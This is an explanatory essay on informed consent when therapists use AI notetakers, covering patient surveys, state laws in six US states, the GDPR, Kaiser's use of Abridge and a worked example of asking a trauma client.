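Benda and colleagues also found that 77% of their 500 respondents would be uncomfortable receiving a mental health diagnosis from an AI program that was right 90% of the time but couldn't explain the diagnosis. If the program was right 98% of the time, 58% would still be uncomfortable.

People probably do want explainable AI, as this result is often taken to mean. But the survey had no question about an equally accurate program that could explain its diagnoses, so it can't show how much an explanation would help. Many of these people may not have wanted a computer to diagnose them at all. In another question, only 25% were comfortable with AI, instead of a professional, telling someone that they had depression.

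The survey does suggest that people want explanations specific to them. About 80% said it was very important to understand the individual factors behind their own risk. A client may have little interest in how a language model predicts words but still want to know why the software links her panic attacks to the bad nights before them. Her therapist could answer by showing her the diary entries.

Technical detail can still impress people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap*, Wang, Yin and Lv (2026) ran experiments in China on how effective people expected counselling from AI or a human expert to be. In one, half of the 200 participants spent more than three minutes reading about a counselling centre's investment in its AI, including its research spending, its expert advisers and its "five-layer mixture-of-experts system". Participants who didn't read this material expected the human to be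 more effective by 1.76 points, compared with 1.16 points among those who did.

In another experiment with 200 people, the material described the centre's safety measures: supervision of its human experts, technical safeguards, a system for responding to signs of suicide risk, and privacy audits. The gap in expected effectiveness was 1.27 points without the material and 0.33 with it.

Information about investment narrowed the gap in perceived competence between AI and human counsellors, but not the gap in perceived risk. Information about safety narrowed only the gap in risk. A therapist who answers a question about privacy by describing how advanced the software is may therefore leave the client as worried as before.

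Wang, Yin and Lv's results are limited evidence about willingness. Participants rated how effective the service would be, and the gap between the AI and the human can also shrink because people think less of the human. Each set of material combined several claims, so we can't separate the effect of the privacy audits from that of the system for suicide risk. Both sets also read like advertising. Few people can assess a "five-layer" system, and participants may have just concluded that a centre with so much to say must be serious. Explanations that work this way make people more confident without helping them understand the service.

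### When fuller information lowers agreement

The 27 patients who withdrew their agreement in Lawrence and colleagues' survey may have been responding to a bad explanation. The expanded text may have raised fears without settling them. It may also have made the notetaker look uniquely risky, because patients rarely read a similar description of how their ordinary records are handled. If so, some of the 27 withdrew because of a false comparison, and a better explanation would have kept their agreement.

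They could equally have been making a better-informed choice. Nearly all the patients said that how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could access it mattered to their decision, and most did not want the vendor to have their data. A patient who agrees before learning where the audio goes and refuses afterwards hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything. On this view, the brief text was the worse explanation, even though more people agreed after reading it, because it left out facts that would have changed some of their answers.

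The second reading seems more likely for many of the 27. At least 42 patients had agreed to the brief text despite objecting to data sharing with the vendor, so more than enough people had a reason to withdraw once they read about corporate involvement. But Lawrence and colleagues don't report how many of the 27 were among those 42, and the first reading could still be true of some.

Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning each client one of several descriptions. One might add only the company's role, another only the storage period and another only the AI's features. Researchers could then ask anyone who refused to explain why in her own words, correct any mistakes and ask again for her consent. A client who had thought the company would sell her recording might agree on learning that it couldn't, but one who minded the company having the recording at all would still refuse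 unless the therapist changed the software.

Clients also differ in how much explanation they want. One heart patient in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* "could not care less" about consenting to AI, while others wanted to consent every time it analysed their data. A participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, wanted to read the AI's note before it went into the medical record. In Bates and colleagues' survey of counselling clients, Madison wanted to know whether information was stored and what risks that carried. Olivia wrote that if her counsellor used AI in or around her sessions, "I would stop going to them." Madison might agree if the answers satisfied her, but a brief text saying that AI is involved would be enough for Olivia to refuse.

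## What consent is required, and does it meet clients' concerns?

In Illinois, Colorado and Maine, a therapist needs a client's written consent before AI records or transcribes a session. Nevada, Utah and Tennessee have also passed laws on AI in mental health care, but these deal mainly with AI that replaces therapists. The consent laws protect clients against secret recording, but they do less for a client who worries about where her words are sent, because Illinois and Colorado don't specifically require therapists to explain that. Neither state requires consent when AI summarises a client's diary instead of her session.

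### What makes consent informed and voluntary

Lawrence and colleagues list four elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. With a notetaker, the therapist must explain what the software does, and the client must understand the explanation, be free to refuse and give permission. A signature proves only that the client gave permission. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist who worked on the study, told NPR that people scroll through consent forms, don't read them or feel pressured to agree. Owens thinks clinicians should always discuss a recording aloud as well.

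It is hard for a client to refuse a therapist they will see again next week, however well the request is worded. Saying no may feel like accusing the therapist of carelessness. One physician in Lawrence and colleagues' study said that "in the moment, power dynamics are not appropriate", and that appointments are too short for the long conversation good consent would need.

Refusing can be awkward even when the clinician complies. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (June 2026), Ligia Pacheco, a social worker who provides therapy to Kaiser Permanente's patients, described a medical appointment she had there. Her doctor told her about the AI notetaker without asking permission. After a moment she refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards. Pacheco later changed doctors.

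The reason a clinician gives for using the software can add to the pressure to consent. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Kaiser's psychiatry service in Oakland, told American Community Media, in a report published by The Markup, that patients often hear that the software reduces doctors' burnout and gives them more time with their families. A patient may feel guilty about declining. A therapist who uses the software to save time can still say so, as long as she adds that she can manage without it.

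Therapists may be under pressure too. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, represents colleagues who have fallen behind on their notes. She said managers often recommend the notetaker to them as a way to avoid further discipline. Therapists in that position have a strong interest in their clients agreeing to its use.

### Professional codes

The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code, which long predates the widespread use of AI notetakers, requires psychologists to get permission from everyone they treat before recording their voices or images. Early in therapy, psychologists must also explain the limits of confidentiality and any involvement of third parties, and give clients a chance to ask questions. A company that receives the audio is arguably such a third party. The association's 2025 guidance on AI advises psychologists to explain a tool's purpose, benefits and risks and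 to obtain consent.

The 2026 code of AAMFT, the American association of family therapists, requires consent before therapists provide care through technology and also addresses consent for recording. Neither standard mentions software that drafts notes. Ezra Lockhart, the family therapist who described clinics' vague signs about AI scribes, recommends a written disclosure, either given when therapy begins or added to existing paperwork. It would explain that the software drafts notes and does not diagnose, that the therapist edits every draft, and that the client can refuse or change her mind, as well as how the company handles the data. Lockhart also suggests discussing it in plain language.

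### What six American states require

The table sets out the main rules. Other laws on privacy and on recording conversations may add to them.

| State | Recording and notes | AI-assisted replies | AI as the therapist | What the client must be told or sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | Written consent if AI records or transcribes | Apparently only about practical arrangements | Banned | That AI will be used and for what purpose; signs |
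| Nevada (2025) | AI may help with notes; therapist must check accuracy | Apparently banned | Banned | Nothing about notes |
| Utah (2025) | Outside the chatbot law | Outside the chatbot law | Allowed, with limits on data sharing and advertising | That the chatbot is AI; no signature |
| Colorado (2026) | Written consent if AI records or transcribes | Unclear for messages | Banned unless a therapist takes part live | That AI will be used and for what purpose; signs |
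| Maine (2026) | Written consent if AI records or transcribes | Probably as in Illinois | Banned | AI's use and purposes, and how data are collected and processed; consents |
| Tennessee (2026) | – | – | AI may not present itself as a qualified professional | – |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has the most demanding definition of consent. Agreement must be written, informed, freely given and revocable. Accepting a general document that mixes AI with unrelated matters doesn't count, so a line about AI in the middle of Ruth's intake form would not secure valid consent. A separate sheet in the same stack of papers probably would. A court might read "informed" as requiring an explanation of storage, but the act requires the written notice to state only that the therapist will use AI and the tool's specific purpose. The act's definition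 of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the consent rule doesn't appear to cover psychiatrists.

Illinois seems to forbid most AI-assisted replies, though no rule there mentions them by name. Therapists may use AI only for support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, which under the act includes written reassurance. When Ruth writes that she can't face Thursday's session, AI could draft an offer of another appointment, but her therapist would have to write any words of comfort. Shaw and Bell's participants would probably approve of this restriction. Illinois therapists also may not let AI detect emotions or mental states, so the emotion recognition that interested the Chinese students would be illegal there.

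Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, in effect since August 2026, requires disclosure of the same two facts as Illinois. It also says a therapist may not deny therapy because a client refuses the recording or later withdraws consent. This protects a client who fears losing her place, although the act doesn't require the therapist to tell her so.

Consent in Colorado also lasts until the purpose or manner of use "materially changes", a term the act doesn't define. When SimplePractice announced that it would start keeping transcripts by default, a Colorado therapist would have had to decide whether that was a material change. The act also exempts some wellness tools, including ones that provide "therapeutic session summaries", if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and carry a clear disclaimer. The exempt tools it lists are mostly for clients, such as journals and breathing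 exercises, but a company might try to claim the exemption for a notetaker.

Maine comes closest to what patients ask for. According to the law firm Orrick, therapists there must tell clients in writing how and why the AI is used and how it collects and processes data. The bill as introduced, Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was more specific, requiring therapists to explain how session data would be stored, kept, used for training and deleted when therapy ended. The Maine Legislature's record shows that legislators amended the bill before the governor signed it in April. An automated summary by BillTrack50 also describes a rule against denying services to clients who refuse.

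Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars therapists from using AI in providing care directly to a patient and bars companies from offering AI programmed to do a therapist's job. Therapists may still use AI to organise and manage notes on individual sessions if they check the results, and *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's association of social workers (NASW Nevada), lists therapy notes among the permitted uses. The act does not require therapists to tell clients that they use AI. Nevada clients therefore have strong protection against AI therapists, which they would recognise anyway, but less against an AI notetaker they might not notice.

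Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. Its supplier may not sell what users write, and may share their health information only in a few circumstances. Neither Illinois nor Colorado gives clients a similar right to an answer when they ask whether AI wrote their therapist's message. Utah also has a separate law on disclosing generative AI, with stricter requirements for licensed health professionals, according to National Law Review's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* (2025).

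According to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026*, Tennessee's law prohibits AI from presenting itself as a qualified mental health professional and lets people sue. This protects people from mistaking a program for a therapist, but it has little to do with therapists who want AI to help with their notes.

### The European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives health data special protection. Explicit consent is one legal basis for using these data. Another is providing health care under a duty of confidentiality, so a therapist may be able to use a notetaker without relying on consent under the GDPR. But she must tell clients who will receive their data and how long the data will be kept, or how that period will be decided. This is almost the reverse of the American approach. In Illinois, for example,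 a client has to sign a consent form but may never learn where the audio goes.

When a therapist does rely on consent, the client must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is also unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. National laws can add requirements. In Germany, for example, it is a crime to record someone's private speech without permission.

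### What Kaiser's patients hear

Kaiser requires clinicians to get consent before they use Abridge, its AI notetaker. But in The Markup's report, several clinicians say that the consent process does not explain how Kaiser handles the recordings, where and for how long it stores them, or who can access them. The clinicians couldn't explain these details because they didn't know them. Marcucci-Morris said that when she and her colleagues asked about safeguards, Kaiser's leaders assured them that the organisation complied with the rules and that technical experts would deal with the rest.

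Kaiser responded that its clinicians don't record anyone without their knowledge and consent. It keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, meets HIPAA's requirements and doesn't use the data to train AI models.

Both accounts could be true. Kaiser answered several questions that the clinicians said they couldn't get answered, and those answers would fit into a few sentences on a consent form. But Kaiser didn't say who can listen to a recording during the 14 days. Marcucci-Morris has a stake in the dispute because she sits on a union bargaining committee, and she doesn't use Abridge with her own patients. A few clinicians' accounts also can't show what patients are told across more than 600 medical offices.

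A Colorado therapist could leave out the same details and still disclose everything the state requires. But she would need written agreement to use a notetaker, so just announcing it, as Pacheco's doctor did, would not be enough.

Better information about recordings would not meet every concern, either. Adriana Webb, a social worker at Kaiser in Los Angeles, said patients with conditions such as HIV often don't even want the diagnosis in their charts. Deleting the audio after 14 days wouldn't help those patients if the diagnosis stayed in the note.

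### Four ways to improve consent

Clinicians most often get verbal approval at the appointment, according to Lawrence and colleagues' review of healthcare organisations' public documents. The researchers propose four changes to this procedure, based on interviews, observation and a survey, but have not compared the new procedures with the old one.

They would first tell patients about the notetaker before the visit, then have the clinician confirm consent in person. Patients and clinicians disagreed about when to ask. One patient wanted the front desk to do it "so the patient doesn't feel pressured into saying yes". A physician preferred to ask just before starting the recording, because otherwise "it feels sneaky somehow". Asking twice could satisfy both. This is easier in weekly therapy than at a one-off medical appointment, because the therapist can raise the subject in one session and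 wait for an answer before the next. Molly Quinn wanted such a delay when she asked to research her therapist's notetaker. The second conversation should only confirm a yes, because revisiting a no would force the client to refuse face to face.

Lawrence and colleagues also suggest letting patients agree to AI in some contexts and not others, such as routine visits but not mental health assessments. This works less well in therapy, where the whole conversation is about mental health and nobody knows in advance where it will lead. If a form asked Ruth which subjects to leave out, she would have to write down "drinking", which she hasn't yet told anyone about. A right to pause the recording without giving a reason would protect her better.

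Their third proposal, a consent form separate from the general form for treatment, is close to what Illinois and Colorado already require. A separate form lets a client refuse the software without appearing to refuse therapy, but a tired client can still sign it without reading it.

The last proposal is to make withdrawal easy and explain its limits. Clients can revoke consent in Illinois and Colorado, but neither state's act gives them a right to have earlier recordings deleted. To withdraw, a client also has to remember that she is being recorded. Lawrence and colleagues cite a suggestion that patients may benefit from periodic reminders. In the older studies of recorded therapy, though, clients often forgot the recorder and seemed more at ease as a result. Reminding Ruth might therefore make her consent more meaningful but also make her more guarded.

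### Proposing a notetaker to a client with a trauma history

A hypothetical client, Nadia, sees her therapist, Peter, every week for post-traumatic stress. A former partner secretly recorded their arguments and threatened to play the recordings to her family. Peter wants to use an AI notetaker.

Peter could reasonably decide not to ask Nadia. The software would mainly save him time, so she would lose little if he kept writing his own notes. But she might like to make that decision herself, and some people with her history might not mind a recording they control. Before asking, Peter should get written answers from the company about who receives the audio, what it keeps and whether it trains models on sessions. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst quoted in The Markup's article, says contracts between health systems and AI companies vary widely on these points. If the company won't answer, Peter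 shouldn't propose the tool.

He raises it with ten minutes left in a session and no device in the room, so Nadia has time to ask questions but doesn't need to decide right away. He might say, "I'd like to use software that records our sessions and drafts my notes. It would save me time, but I can manage without it." Kym Tolson, a therapist who also consults for the notetaker company Berries, told NPR that her notes now take about two minutes per client instead of 15 to 20.

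Peter gives Nadia a page to take home. It lists the company's name, how long the company keeps the audio and transcript, who can read them and what else the company does with them. It also states that Peter corrects every note and that refusing won't change her fee or her place in therapy. He doesn't mention her former partner, because she should be able to say no without having to discuss him.

Nadia replies from home on a short form where yes and no are equally easy to choose. If she doesn't reply, Peter treats that as a no, unlike Quinn's therapist.

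If Nadia refuses, Peter thanks her, continues with his own notes and doesn't raise it again. He may be curious about her reasons, and in some kinds of therapy he would normally explore them, but doing so here would turn a free choice into one she has to justify. Colorado can forbid him to end her therapy over a refusal, but no law can keep him from seeming disappointed or a little colder the next week, so he needs to avoid that himself.

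If Nadia agrees, Peter asks again aloud before the first recording and puts the device where she can see it. Either of them can pause it, and she never has to explain why. They agree to leave it off whenever they work directly on her memories of the abuse. If she suspects that the device is still recording when paused, Peter takes it out of the room. If she later realises that she didn't want something recorded, and the software can't delete part of a session, Peter discards the whole recording and writes the note himself.

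Before she agrees, Nadia needs to know that "deleted" may apply only to the audio. Berries told NPR that it deletes audio immediately, but it stores transcripts on its servers. For someone who fears that her words could be used against her, a complete transcript may be almost as frightening as a recording. The final note is harder to remove than either, because American therapists generally have to keep clinical records for years, and HIPAA gives clients a right to request corrections but not erasure. If Nadia withdraws later, Peter can stop recording and ask the company to delete what it holds, but he can't promise to erase his notes. Deleting the company's files also won't undo any model training it has already done on her sessions.

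Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, or tested any part of it with trauma clients deciding whether to allow a notetaker. The table gives the basis for each step.

| Step | Closest test | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the session | None | Patients' and clinicians' preferences; Colorado law |
| Explaining where data go | Two consent texts in general medicine; a privacy promise for an imagined chatbot | The ethical argument that people should know what they are agreeing to |
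| Saying that Peter checks each note | Labels for an AI smartwatch | Patients hold clinicians responsible for errors |
| Promising that refusal has no cost | None | Ethical argument; Colorado bans denying therapy |
| Answering in private | None | Ethical argument; one patient's wish to avoid pressure |
| Pausing without a reason | None | Ethical argument; patients sometimes ask doctors to pause |
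| Deleting recordings | Chatbot users predicted that deletion would make them more willing | Ethical argument |

Fuller information lowered agreement in Lawrence and colleagues' survey. Peter should still explain, because Nadia has a right to know even if the explanation makes her less likely to agree.

### Couples and families

When Peter sees a couple, he needs both partners' permission to use the notetaker, because the American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists to get permission from everyone whose voice they record. A partner who refuses may have to resist both Peter and the other partner. Peter can ask each of them separately and, if either refuses, say only that he'll keep writing his own notes, but a partner who agreed can easily work out that the other refused.

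Asking separately is especially important when one partner may be violent or controlling, because a frightened partner might agree to whatever the other wants. Lawrence and colleagues cite a legal commentary suggesting that AI recording may be inappropriate in conversations about partner violence. In that case, Peter should leave the software off without asking either partner to decide.

Couples also need to agree in advance on what happens to the recordings if they separate. One partner may want everything deleted while the other wants to use it as evidence in a custody case. Alvarez lists child custody among the areas where mental health information can be used against people, and a transcript of an argument could do more damage than a therapist's short summary. The safest arrangement is for the company to delete audio and transcripts as soon as Peter approves each note, before either partner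 has a reason to want them.

The note can also be unfair to one of them. Lockhart warns in AAMFT's magazine that the software tends to describe individual symptoms instead of what happens between people, and can attribute words to the wrong speaker. Such a misattribution could turn one partner's threat into the other's. Lockhart compared an AI summary of a real session with his own notes and found that it had left out the patient's exact words about her relationships. One session can't show how common such omissions are, but it gives couples a good reason to ask how carefully the therapist checks who said what.

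A parent or guardian may be able to give legal consent for a child, but the child is the one who has to talk. A 15-year-old whose mother has signed the form may still say very little if she thinks her mother could read the transcript. Peter should ask for the girl's consent too, tell her what her mother could see, and leave the notetaker off if she doesn't want it.
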